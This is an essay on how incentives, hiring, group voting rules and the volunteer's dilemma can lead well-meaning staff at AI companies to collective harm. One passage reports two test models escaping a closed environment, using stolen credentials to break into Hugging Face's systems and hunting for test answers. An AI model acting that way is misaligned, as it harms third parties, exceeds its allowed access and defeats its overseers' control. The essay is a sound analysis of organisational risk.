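# Why well-intentioned employees can produce harmful collective outcomes inside AI companies

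## The question, and how an AI company is organised

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many of their employees think the technology could do great harm, and some think it could end human life, yet they build more capable versions every year. Economists, sociologists and safety engineers have long studied how organisations of conscientious people cause harm, and several of their explanations might apply to AI companies.

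On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement about the risk that AI systems will soon do most of the work of building their successors. They asked the US government to back joint work between countries on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier", meaning to slow AI development on purpose if necessary. By 2 August the statement had 1,324 signatories (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). A GitHub user saved a copy of the names and comments on the first day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). One signatory, Nicholas Joseph, is helping to produce the acceleration he worries about. He leads the team at Anthropic that trains the base models behind Claude. He wrote that the models do more of his team's work every month and have greatly increased its rate of progress, and that "a rapid acceleration in capabilities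 might be dangerous for society".

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in October 2026 and explained why in an essay for *The Atlantic*. In a passage quoted in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, he called his colleagues "smart" and said that they "work hard, and try to make good choices". But he complained that the company, rushing from one launch to the next, took less care than he thought the work needed. If he is right about both his colleagues and the company, individual employees' good choices did not add up to good choices by OpenAI.

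### Who does what

Frontier AI companies have grown very quickly. Anthropic grew from 85 employees at the start of 2023 to 300 by the end of that year, according to Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*. By June 2026 it had about 5,000, according to Mentat's *The first frontier lab files*. Most of its staff therefore joined after other people had settled the company's plans and habits.

Pretraining teams feed a new model enormous amounts of text and other data and adjust it until it predicts that data well. The work takes thousands of specialised chips and a large infrastructure staff to keep them running. Post-training teams then make this base model usable by training it on examples of good answers and rewarding it for completing tasks, so that it follows instructions and refuses certain requests. Product engineers build a chatbot or a coding tool around the model, and sales staff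 find customers.

"Safety" covers several different jobs. Alignment researchers study how to make a model pursue the aims its developers intended. Red teams attack the company's own models to find failures before outsiders do. Other groups test for dangerous abilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, or watch for misuse after release, or write the safety report that accompanies a launch. Policy staff deal with governments and help draft the company's public commitments. Senior leaders divide money, people and chips among these teams and set launch dates. They answer to a board whose powers depend on the company's legal form.

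These groups have different views of the company. *Reflections on OpenAI*, by a former employee, describes research, product and sales teams working to very different time horizons, with some teams sprinting constantly while others looked after long training runs. When the writer was new and asked about the plan for the next quarter, there wasn't one, although OpenAI later adopted quarterly planning. An employee at such a company can know their own work thoroughly and have little idea what everyone's work adds up to.

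### From training to release

After pretraining and post-training, staff test a model for danger as well as usefulness. The danger tests follow the company's safety framework, a published policy that states which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if a model has them. OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, sorts risks into tiers. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that OpenAI has pledged to pause development for risks in the highest tier, "critical", until it can build better controls.

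Safety staff report the test results in what the industry calls a system card, and leaders decide whether to launch. At OpenAI, a board committee has the final say on safety decisions, according to *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, an article in the Chinese outlet 新智元. According to the same article, Robinson led the drafting of the current framework and oversaw the safety reports for twelve launches. After three and a half years, he was among the longest-serving people at the company.

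The tests do sometimes stop a launch. Constantin noted that in the week Robinson resigned, OpenAI shelved the release of a model called Astra because it had failed the company's own safety tests. The US government has also intervened. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

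The process continues after launch. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) describes a practice OpenAI calls "iterative deployment", in which the company releases a system, looks for problems and strengthens the safeguards when they emerge. Staff learn things this way that they could hardly learn in a laboratory, but users encounter some of the failures first.

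Harm can also come before launch. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment, reached the open internet and used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI staff had been measuring the models' skill at cyberattacks, and the models were looking for the answers to the test. Nolan reported that one model was a research prototype OpenAI never meant to release, so the damage happened without any decision to launch it. Several outside experts thought the episode might have crossed the "critical" threshold, but OpenAI had not confirmed whether it did.

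### How staff are paid

Employees receive a salary and equity, which consists of shares in the company or options to buy shares at a fixed price. Equity vests, meaning that the employee gains ownership of it in instalments, usually over several years. Anyone who leaves early gives up the unvested part. Even vested shares are hard to sell while a company is private, because there is no public market for them. Companies therefore arrange tender offers, in which investors or the company itself buy shares from staff.

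About 600 OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025, according to *还没IPO，OpenAI 600名员工已套现66亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 36氪. About 75 of them reached the individual limit of $30 million, and the rest received an average of about $8.3 million each. Only people who had held their shares for two years could sell. By August 2026 OpenAI had bought back about $7 billion more from current and former staff, the financial site 金融界 reported in *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026).

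OpenAI's valuation rose from $500 billion to $852 billion between the two sales. Part of that rise was new investors' money, but anyone who had kept their shares was considerably richer on paper. Some Anthropic employees may have held back from a sale earlier in 2026 because they expected a better price after a public listing, according to 金融界. A person's wealth can therefore depend on the company's success for years after their shares vest, although a single sale can end much of that dependence.

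### Externalities, collective action and harm

An externality is a cost of a decision that falls on people other than those who make it. Ullas Gargi, an engineer at Meta, used air conditioning as an example when he signed the July statement. An air conditioner cools its owner's room, but for decades the gases in these machines also thinned the ozone layer, which shields everyone from ultraviolet light. Neither the owners nor the manufacturers paid for that damage, and governments eventually dealt with the problem by treaty.

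AI fits the pattern imperfectly. Hugging Face was harmed by a test it had no part in, which is an externality. A catastrophe, however, would also harm the staff of AI companies, as the Google engineer Jon Wolverton pointed out in his comment on the statement. Even so, each employee would bear only a tiny fraction of the total loss, while keeping all of their own salary and stock.

A collective action problem is a situation in which each person does best by acting one way, though all would be better off if everyone acted another way. When one person at a concert stands up to see better, the people behind have to stand too, and soon everyone is standing with no better view than before. Nobody gains by being the first to sit down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the same reasoning to AI companies: all might be safer if all slowed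 down, but a company that slows alone risks losing to its rivals. The comparison is imperfect, because a company can evidently stop by itself for a while after a scare. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause training, and Fortune (2026) reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause. It is much less clear whether a company could stay stopped while rivals caught up.

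A "harmful collective outcome" is either harm that a company's work has already done to users or third parties, or serious risk that its work imposes on the public, even if the harm never occurs. The OECD makes a similar distinction between incidents and hazards in its public monitor of AI events, which includes entries such as *AI Industry Employees Petition US Government to Slow AI Development* (2026). Both kinds of outcome are collective because they result from the decisions of many people. The definition leaves open whether any of those people foresaw or wanted the outcome, since that is in dispute.

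Past harm is fairly easy to establish, but risk has to be estimated, and estimates vary enormously. According to Fortune, the typical respondent in a 2022 AI Impacts survey of machine learning researchers put a 5 per cent chance on AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe. A company that takes a one-in-twenty chance with other people's lives has wronged them even if nothing happens. Someone who puts the chance near zero will answer that, for catastrophe at least, there is no harm to explain.

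### Three explanations

The structural explanation is that harmful outcomes come from how a company arranges its decisions, incentives and information, without anyone intending them. Speakers at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Safety in Context* (2025) described how this happens in ordinary workplaces. Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, observed that rewarding workers for being accident-free can lead them to stop reporting accidents. Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School said that oppressive hierarchies and the fear of seeming incompetent are among the things that keep people from voicing safety concerns. Standards can also drift as people come to accept a breach of a safety norm because no disaster has followed, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan called normalisation of deviance. Some AI staff describe their industry in structural terms. Jeremy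 Hadfield of Anthropic wrote in July that he had seen how the pace of AI "puts pressure on labs to cut corners on safety".

The amoral calculator explanation is that leaders are responsible because they weighed the danger against the gain and knowingly accepted it. They knew that the danger might be real. Time reported that Altman, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. When Anthropic filed for a public share offering in October 2026, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from its prospectus, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), that the core business plan is to have AI systems improve their successors and that the company will not slow frontier development on its own. Mowshowitz is a critic, but he was summarising a document in which the company had to describe its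 business to investors. The name "amoral calculator" is harsher than the explanation requires, because a leader may knowingly accept a risk in the sincere belief that careful people at the frontier are better than careless ones.

Most employees may also see little to refuse. An Axios newsletter reported that most people at these companies remained optimistic that the technology could be steered without serious damage to society. On the first day, 533 Anthropic employees, roughly one in ten, signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Fear of the employer is unlikely to explain most of the missing signatures, because Amodei had signed. Some people may not have seen the statement yet, or may not have wanted to involve the US government.

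The signatures are also weak evidence of alarm. The signatories' comments, reported in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, show that they disagreed with one another. Danny Sawyer of Google thought a badly handled attempt at pacing could do more harm than good. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, considered good outcomes the most likely but signed because the chance of a catastrophe was still worth taking seriously. Many employees may hold a similar view to Kratzer's and be worried enough to sign while still being content to keep working.

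Different evidence would support each of the three explanations. The structural explanation gains support if a warning existed inside a company but never reached the people who decided, or if the same staff grew more cautious after reporting lines or pay changed. Messages in which leaders discuss a specific danger and then go ahead would favour knowing choice, and so would a sharp difference in conduct between two companies that face the same competition under different leaders. If employees do not share the concern, anonymous surveys should find that they rate the risk low, and people who have sold their shares and could afford to leave should carry on much as before. Even then, if the company hired only people who were not worried, the cause would lie partly in its hiring.

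The hardest case to classify is a leader who would slow down if rivals did. Competition narrows the leader's options, but the leader still chooses knowingly among those that remain. It helps to ask whether another person in the same job would have acted differently. If almost anyone would have done the same, structure explains more than character does. The answer can differ by outcome, because a botched test and a decade-long race may have quite different causes.

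### The kinds of evidence

Theorists can prove that careful people will reach a reckless decision under certain assumptions, but not that a particular company meets those assumptions. Investigators of accidents in spaceflight or the oil industry could often demand documents and testimony, so their reports are far more detailed than anything available on AI companies. However, these reports are written only after disasters, so there are none on organisations that had the same bad habits but better luck. Experimenters can change one condition at a time and observe the effect, but their subjects are usually volunteers with a few dollars at stake rather than their careers.

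The conduct of AI companies is the most direct evidence, but the companies control most of the documents. Employees and former employees know things that no outsider does. But those who speak publicly are self-selected, and many own shares in the company they describe or left it after a disagreement. Robinson saw twelve launches, all from within OpenAI's safety team.

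## Theory of incentives: how pay, promotion and hiring change what a company does

Universities hope for good teaching but promote their staff mainly for research. The management scholar Steven Kerr used this example in a 1975 paper about organisations that reward one behaviour while hoping for another. In an updated version, *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (1995), he observed that people find out which activities are rewarded and do those, or pretend to, often neglecting everything else.

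An AI company would fit Kerr's pattern if its leaders asked for careful safety work but promoted the people who shipped models on time. The leaders might be sincere but find launches easier to judge, because a launch has a date and brings in revenue. When safety work succeeds, often nothing happens, and it is hard to tell whether anything would have happened without it. However, Kerr also thought that some organisations were getting the behaviour they had wanted all along, whatever they said in public. A gap between what leaders ask for and what they reward is therefore compatible with both the structural and the amoral calculator explanations.

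### Two tasks, only one of them measurable

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models this problem mathematically. Earlier models usually gave the worker a single task, so a bigger reward simply meant more effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom gave the worker several tasks, some easier to measure than others. They used the example of teachers paid according to their pupils' test scores. These teachers may work harder at the basic skills in the test, but may also spend less time on curiosity and clear writing, which the test doesn't measure.

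We can apply their reasoning to an engineer at an AI company who divides her effort between shipping (e1) and safety (e2). She gets a bonus b for each unit of shipping. Nobody can measure her safety work well enough to pay for it, but she cares about it and values each unit at v = 1. Her effort reduces her payoff by ½(e1² + e2²) + 0.5·e1·e2. The last term means that the more she does of one task, the more tiring each extra unit of the other becomes.

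She adds effort to each task until the burden of one more unit equals her gain from it. This means b = e1 + 0.5·e2 for shipping and v = e2 + 0.5·e1 for safety. Solving these equations gives e1 = (b − 0.5v)/0.75 and e2 = (v − 0.5b)/0.75.

| Bonus b | Shipping effort | Safety effort | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

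As the bonus rises from 0.5 to 2, her safety effort falls from 1 to 0, although she cares about safety just as much. She would report the same level of concern in an anonymous survey whatever the bonus. Her manager sees her ship more and work harder overall.

Promotion, praise or a larger share of the company's chips would have the same effect as a cash bonus if they depended on shipping. This matters because, according to Hoodline (2025), a local news site citing the Wall Street Journal, the one-off payments reported at OpenAI were meant to stop rivals from hiring away key researchers, not to reward launches.

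The result depends on the two tasks competing. If the last term in the cost of effort were −0.5·e1·e2, each task would make the other easier, and a bonus of 1 would raise her safety effort to 2. Some work at AI companies is probably like this. A model that follows instructions reliably is both safer and easier to sell, so rewards for a better product also encourage that part of safety work. They do much less to encourage research into dangers that no customer has encountered yet.

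The engineer's own motivation matters too. Holmstrom and Milgrom assumed that people will do some work without any incentive because they enjoy it. In the example, an engineer with v = 1.75 would put one full unit of effort into safety even with a bonus of 2. A company can look for such people or try to strengthen the motivation of its current employees. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008), a reply to Kerr, complained that researchers had come to treat measurement and pay as enough to get the behaviour a company wants, and had stopped studying other ways to influence employees.

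The simplest remedy that Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests is to reward the measurable task less. In their example, a homeowner wants a builder to finish on time, but also wants care and good advice, which no contract can specify. If the job is worthless without the care, the best contract pays a fixed sum with no bonus for speed. This may be why so many jobs pay a fixed salary.

Another remedy is to assign hard-to-measure tasks to separate employees on steady pay, while those with easily measured tasks earn strong performance rewards. A separate safety team follows this logic. But Holmstrom and Milgrom warned that some tasks cannot be separated, since a worker can always hurry at the expense of detail. For example, the engineer who runs a training job decides how carefully to check it, and a safety team can't make that decision for her.

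Firms can also use rules where they cannot measure performance. A rule against launching before safety tests are complete limits what an engineer can gain by rushing. Firms can also change rewards to favour caution. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) pointed to protected reporting systems in aviation and medicine, which make it safe to report a hazard and ensure that the report has consequences. It argued that without such systems, a safety culture depends on voluntary commitments that bad incentives routinely undermine.

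### A company that follows only its finances

The same model also shows which bonus would suit the company best. Suppose that a unit of shipping is worth 2 to the company, and that the company can measure shipping perfectly. The best bonus is then 2 minus half the value to the company of a unit of safety work. If an accident would cost the company enough to make safety work worth 2 as well, the company should offer a bonus of 1, and the engineer will do some of each. If outsiders would bear all the cost of an accident, safety work is worth nothing to the company, so it should offer 2, and the engineer will do no safety work. The bonus in the second case is the right one for the company's finances, so it isn't a mistake of the kind Kerr described, even though it leaves the public carrying the risk.

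Courts are supposed to correct this by making companies pay for the harm they cause, but a company cannot pay more than it has. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates a liability of $100,000 exactly like one that creates a liability of $30,000. Suppose an AI company with assets of $100 billion could cause a disaster costing $1 trillion, and could reduce the chance of it from 2 per cent to 1 per cent by spending $2 billion. The precaution would save the public $10 billion on average, but it would save the company only $1 billion, because the most the company can lose is $100 billion. A company that cared only about money would not spend the $2 billion.

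Kovarik (2025) argued in *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that bankruptcy and the end of the world are equally bad for a company that follows only its finances. He imagined such a company choosing between two options. Option A has a 10 per cent chance of destroying the world and otherwise changes nothing, while Option B is certain to lose the company 20 per cent of its market share. If losing a fifth of its market share lowers the company's value by a fifth, A costs 10 per cent of that value on average and B costs 20 per cent. On financial grounds the company should choose A, even though every employee might prefer B.

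Kovarik did not claim that real companies behave like this. He expected the push towards profit to be stronger where competition is fiercer and more money is at stake, but was unsure how strong it was compared with other motives, such as a company's stated mission.

One objection is that the largest companies could pay for a great deal of harm. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) considered a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover. He concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could almost certainly pay it, but that it might well bankrupt many of the startups. The startups' finances have changed since then. Trout used a valuation of about $60 billion for Anthropic, and when the company went public in November 2026, its employees' equity alone was worth about four times that. A high share price makes it much easier for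 a company to raise cash, although it is not cash itself.

This objection holds for a $20 billion accident but not for the disasters Kovarik had in mind, which no company could pay for. But Trout doubted the theory more generally, because it ignores future profits and everything people value besides money. He guessed that neither Sam Altman nor Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. He thought the race for market share mattered at least as much as limited liability. If he is right, making AI companies pay for accidents would help less than Shavell's model suggests.

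Reputation also makes companies more careful, because customers can leave after an accident long before a court reaches a verdict. Trout argued that markets encourage care best for small risks and for accidents that harm a product's own users, and much less well for catastrophes that harm other people. A company guided by its reputation might therefore work much harder to stop its chatbot from insulting customers than to prevent a rare disaster.

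### Equity as an incentive

Anthropic's public listing showed how much money employees can have at stake. At the offering price of $83 a share, the options and stock units of its roughly 5,300 employees were worth about $232.5 billion, or an average of $43.9 million each, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). That average overstates the typical employee's gain, because employees must pay to turn their options into shares and a minority of early staff probably hold much of the total. Even so, the listing made thousands of them millionaires, Compton (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*.

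Equity on this scale gives an employee little reason to work harder. The average Anthropic employee holds less than one part in 5,300 of the company, so if her extra work adds $1 million to its value, she gains less than $190. The company's big decisions affect her wealth far more. If a long pause in development cut the share price by 10 per cent, the average holder would lose about $4.4 million. If the company had doubled in value before the pause, she would lose twice as much. The personal cost of slowing down rises with the company's value, and investors tend to value an AI company more highly as its models become more capable.

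Equity can also encourage caution. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, people who own an asset take better care of it than people who merely use it, and a shareholder has reason to fear a scandal or a ruinous lawsuit. But this incentive applies only to harm that would lower the share price. Wealth may also free employees from financial incentives and make it easier to follow their consciences, since another million dollars matters much less to someone who already has forty million. The theory does not settle which effect is stronger.

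A leader may also take risks without holding equity. Fore (2026), in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*, reported that Altman had no equity in the company and a salary of $76,000. Shares therefore cannot directly explain his decisions, though they may affect his staff's.

*Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each co-founder holds about 240 million shares and that all seven have promised to give most of their wealth away. Each stake was worth about $20 billion at the offering price. The promise makes it less likely that they are working for personal luxury, but the amount they can give still depends on the share price. A founder who expects to save many lives with the money may care more about raising the price than a selfish founder would.

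### Who joins, who rises and who leaves

Hiring can change what a company does even if no employee responds to money. In a simple example from Kovarik's post, the true risk from a company's work is 10 per cent, and people's estimates of it vary at random. If the company hires only people who think the risk is low enough to accept, all its employees will honestly but wrongly believe that the work is justified.

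Suppose people's estimates of the risk follow a bell curve centred on the true 10 per cent, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and only those who put the risk below 5 per cent are willing to join. That group is about 16 per cent of people, and their average estimate is about 2.4 per cent. (The curve gives a few people impossible estimates below zero, and counting those as zero raises the average to about 2.6.) The average employee therefore believes the risk is about a quarter of its true size, even though nobody in the company is lying or has been bribed.

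Milder selection has a similar effect. If everyone who puts the risk below 10 per cent is willing to join, half of all people qualify and their average estimate is about 6 per cent. The bias comes from disagreement, because if everybody's estimate were close to 10 per cent there would be hardly any optimists to hire. Estimates of the risk from AI differ enormously, so selection can produce a large bias.

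A company can end up with employees who worry less about risk even if no recruiter asks about it, because worried people may not apply. Kovarik thought such mechanisms mostly arise without anyone planning them, as competition favours companies whose habits help their profits. He added that a company might also end up with people who are shy about speaking up or compliant in other ways.

The calculation assumes that the public is right about the risk on average. If the true risk were 2 per cent and the public overestimated it, the same hiring would produce a company whose employees were nearly correct. Selection therefore cannot show that AI employees are too optimistic. But their agreement is weak evidence about the risk, because people who disagreed were less likely to work there.

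Promotion can repeat the process inside the company. A company might start with equal numbers of engineers who concentrate on shipping and on safety, and in each round promote 30 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second. After three rounds, about 77 per cent of those promoted every time would come from the shipping side, and they would set the launch dates. The difference in any single round might look too small to matter.

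Departures can have the same effect. Suppose half of a company's staff are worried about its work, and each year 20 per cent of the worried leave but only 10 per cent of the others. With no new hiring, the worried make up about 36 per cent of the staff after five years, although nobody has changed their mind. Each person may resign out of conscience, but together the resignations leave fewer people who would object to the next risk. Leo Gao of OpenAI, replying to Kovarik's post, thought that both kinds of selection were real there. When a company fires dissenters, they also face a coordination problem, since each may expect to be replaced by someone more willing.

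Unvested equity slows these departures by making it expensive to leave. This keeps worried employees at the company, where they can still object, but it also gives them a reason to avoid trouble. According to Hoodline, OpenAI dropped its rule that new staff had to stay six months before any of their equity vested. OpenAI made the change to compete for talent, but it also means that a recruit who is alarmed by what they see in the first few months can leave without losing all their equity.

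These mechanisms are hard to test from outside a company. The best evidence would be private estimates of risk from applicants, new recruits, senior staff and people who left, collected in the same way at several companies. If recruits were no more optimistic than rejected applicants, and leavers no more worried than those who stayed, selection on beliefs would be a poor explanation. In the discussion under his post, Kovarik warned against explaining away every such failed test. A company might select for a belief indirectly, for example by judging whether candidates fit its culture, but a defender of the theory can always propose a still more indirect mechanism and so never accept that no selection is happening.

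A company can also deliberately hire people who are worried about AI. Doing so would offset some of the pressure towards optimism, but it would not necessarily produce accurate beliefs. In the earlier example, a company that hired only people who put the risk above 15 per cent would have an average estimate of about 17.6 per cent, as far above the truth as the optimists' average was below it.

Hiring people who worry about AI can also fill a company with employees who are too confident that it is part of the solution. Someone who thinks AI is very dangerous will usually join a company that builds it only if they think that company reduces the danger. A commenter on Kovarik's post thought this belief was at least as important as the mechanisms Kovarik had described. Many employees accept some risk because they expect a less responsible company to gain power if their own goes bankrupt. The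 commenter did not think this reasoning was obviously wrong, but found it worrying that people at so many different companies believed it of their own employer, since they cannot all be working for the most responsible one.

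## Theory of group decisions: how a group can choose what no member would

Pay and hiring affect a company by changing what individual employees do or believe. But the way a company combines their judgements can be enough to make it take a risk they all oppose.

### Three reviewers and one launch

Suppose an AI company launches a model only after finding that the model lacks a dangerous capability, that its safeguards hold up under attack, and that the company's monitoring would catch misuse. Three reviewers decide each finding by majority vote, and each reviewer doubts a different finding.

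| | No dangerous capability | Safeguards hold | Monitoring works | Safe to launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reviewer B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Reviewer C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The three reviewers reason soundly and vote honestly, and every finding passes by two votes to one, so the company launches. But all three think the launch is unsafe and would have said so if asked.

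Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives a workplace example with the same pattern of votes. Three workers who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Majorities agree that the danger is serious, that the guard would work and that they can bear the loss of pay, but each worker rejects one of these points and so opposes the purchase. If the group follows its votes on the three points, it buys the guard anyway. The dilemma can therefore make a group either more cautious or more reckless than its members.

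This outcome need not be rare. If each of three reviewers doubts one of the three findings at random, the chance that they all doubt different ones, so that every finding passes, is 6 in 27, or about 22 per cent. In a panel of nine, a finding fails only if at least five reviewers doubt it, and the chance that the panel approves a launch all nine think unsafe rises to about 57 per cent. A bigger panel tends to spread the doubts more evenly, so each finding is more likely to pass.

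The dilemma arises only if reviewers doubt different things. If they differ only in how cautious they are, with the more cautious sharing all the others' doubts and adding some of their own, the majority votes are always consistent with one another. A company that recruits specialists in different dangers is therefore more exposed to the dilemma than one whose reviewers all worry about the same things.

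List and Pettit proved that a better way of counting votes would not solve this problem. They considered procedures that work for any combination of consistent individual views, give every member equal weight, and settle every question by the same rule, using only the votes on that question. No such procedure always produces a group view that is consistent, answers every question, and includes whatever follows from those answers, so a group has to give up at least one of these requirements.

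### What a vote on the launch itself would cost

The obvious remedy is to have the reviewers vote directly on whether to launch. In the example, they would unanimously reject the launch. If they vote honestly, this method never approves a launch that the vote on findings would have stopped, because anyone who thinks the launch is safe must also accept all three findings.

But the company would then have rejected the launch while officially accepting every reason for it. It couldn't tell its engineers what to fix, or explain the decision by pointing to its published safety framework. It would also block more safe models. Suppose each reviewer judges each finding correctly 80 per cent of the time, with every judgement independent of the others. If a model is safe on all three counts, the vote on findings approves it 72 per cent of the time and the vote on the launch only 52 per cent. If one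 of the findings is false, the vote on findings wrongly approves the model 8.3 per cent of the time and the vote on the launch 4.5 per cent, roughly half as often.

A group can also require more than a simple majority. With four questions to settle (the three findings and the launch), the group's answers cannot contradict one another if each needs more than three quarters of the votes, which in a panel of three means all of them. List and Pettit warned that groups with such rules often cannot decide anything. That matters less for a launch than for most decisions, because a company that fails to agree can wait, although its sales staff may object to the delay.

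Or the group can give one person the final say, which is closer to what AI companies do. This removes the inconsistency, but the leader may see only a summary showing that all three findings passed, and so would not learn that the reviewers all opposed the launch. A company could prevent this by asking each reviewer one more question, "Do you think we should launch?", and giving the leader the answers.

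### Separate teams with separate checklists

That extra question helps much less if a different team checks each finding. Suppose the capability, safeguards and monitoring teams each sign a separate checklist. If each team is 90 per cent sure of its own finding, and their errors are independent, the chance that all three findings are true is only 73 per cent. A 27 per cent chance of error might alarm everyone involved, but nobody has calculated it. Whereas each reviewer in the discursive dilemma already opposes the launch, here there may be no opposition to discover until someone combines the findings.

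The 27 per cent figure applies only if the launch needs all three findings to be right. If any one of them would be enough to prevent harm, because monitoring catches whatever the safeguards miss, then harm occurs only if all three are wrong, and the chance of that is 0.1 per cent. Safety staff often build layers of protection for this reason. But this calculation also assumes that the errors are independent, and a trick that gets past the safeguards may also get past the monitoring.

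Kovarik described an extreme version in *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*. Recognising a risk might require knowing facts A, B and C, while separate teams each know only one of them and rarely talk. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, a name that can mislead because no one has to hide anything. Leo Gao of OpenAI, replying to Kovarik's post, doubted that divided information explained much of his colleagues' lack of worry so far. But he also said that teams stop talking to each other by default as a company grows, and that even when they talk, getting them to change course often takes a lot of work from senior people.

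### Why everyone may stay silent

An employee who sees a danger may hope that a colleague will report it. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) models a group in which one person's action is enough to benefit everyone, but whoever acts ends up worse off than those who don't.

Suppose N employees notice the same flaw before a launch. If at least one of them speaks up, the company fixes it, and the fix is worth b to each of them. Anyone who speaks up suffers a harm c, which might be an awkward meeting or a damaged career. They decide separately, and each speaks up with probability p.

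An employee who speaks up gets b − c for certain. One who stays silent gets b if any of the other N − 1 speaks, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)^(N−1). If speaking were the better choice, everyone would speak, and then each could safely leave it to the others. If silence were better, nobody would speak, and then each would want to. So when everyone behaves alike, the two choices must be worth the same:

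b − c = b × [1 − (1 − p)^(N−1)]

This simplifies to (1 − p)^(N−1) = c/b. Each person's chance of staying silent is therefore 1 − p = (c/b)^(1/(N−1)), and the chance that all N stay silent is this number multiplied by itself N times:

(1 − p)^N = (c/b)^(N/(N−1))

If speaking up costs 20 per cent of what the fix is worth to each observer, the results are as follows.

| Observers | Chance that each speaks | Chance that nobody speaks |
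|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 20% |

A danger that a hundred people can see is more likely to go unreported than one that only two can see. As the group grows, each person relies more on the others to report it, and this more than cancels the benefit of extra observers. Employees gain nothing on average from being able to leave the report to someone else. Each gets b − c, the benefit of a report minus the burden of making it, which is what they would get by always speaking up.

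The personal loss from speaking up matters more than the size of the group. If that loss equals 80 per cent of the benefit, the chance that all ten observers stay silent is 78 per cent. If it exceeds the benefit, even a lone observer stays silent. The benefit, b, includes only what the fix is worth to the employee, while most of the benefit of preventing a disaster goes to strangers. An employee who could lose $1 million of unvested equity by speaking up, and who values the fix at less than that, will keep quiet unless she feels a duty to speak.

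*Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018) notes that the model also has equilibria in which exactly one person acts and the rest rely on them. A company can reach one of these by giving a named person the job of raising the alarm, provided that the job doesn't do that person more harm than good.

Large groups may also do better than Diekmann's formula implies. In the model in *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025), the cost to each volunteer falls exponentially as more people volunteer. If speaking alone costs 20 per cent of the benefit, the cost to each speaker is 4 per cent with two speakers and 0.8 per cent with three. The chance of silence is then about 0.2 per cent with two observers and 0.1 per cent with ten. Costs probably don't fall that fast in a real company, but twenty critics are harder to punish than one. People also differ in what they have to lose. Battaglini and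 Palfrey showed in *Welfare in the Volunteer's Dilemma* that when costs vary and are private, the average member does better as the group grows, even where the chance of success does not always rise. A large company is more likely to employ somebody with little to lose by speaking, such as a person who is rich or about to leave anyway. In laboratory experiments reported in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (2017), Goeree, Holt and Smith found that total silence became rarer in larger groups, contrary to the theory.

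### "Someone else would do it"

If managers hear an employee's objection and go ahead anyway, the employee must choose whether to do the work. According to the replaceability argument, refusing changes nothing because someone else will do the work. Gao wrote that people at OpenAI "absolutely do argue" this, and that they also apply the argument to the company, saying that another developer would carry on if OpenAI stopped.

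The argument is more persuasive when the replacement would be worse. A commenter on Ellen's *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argued that if a safety-minded person turns down a job at an AI company, someone less skilled and less concerned about safety will take it, and the company's shared beliefs will shift away from concern about safety. The commenter thought this justified taking even jobs that make models more capable, partly because colleagues dismiss a safety specialist's worries more easily than an engineer's.

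Kovarik showed how a company could overcome the opposition of its entire staff when each employee is easy to replace. In one hypothetical case, ten engineers all object to a project. The company can replace one of them within a week, but losing six at once would stop the project for months. Managers announce that anyone who refuses to work on it must leave. An engineer who refuses alone loses her job and delays the project by only a week, so she complies, and the other nine reason the same way. She would refuse if five others joined her, because the company could not dismiss all six without stopping the project, but it deals with each engineer separately. The example shows only that this is possible, and Gao thought dismissals over concern about catastrophic risk were very rare at OpenAI.

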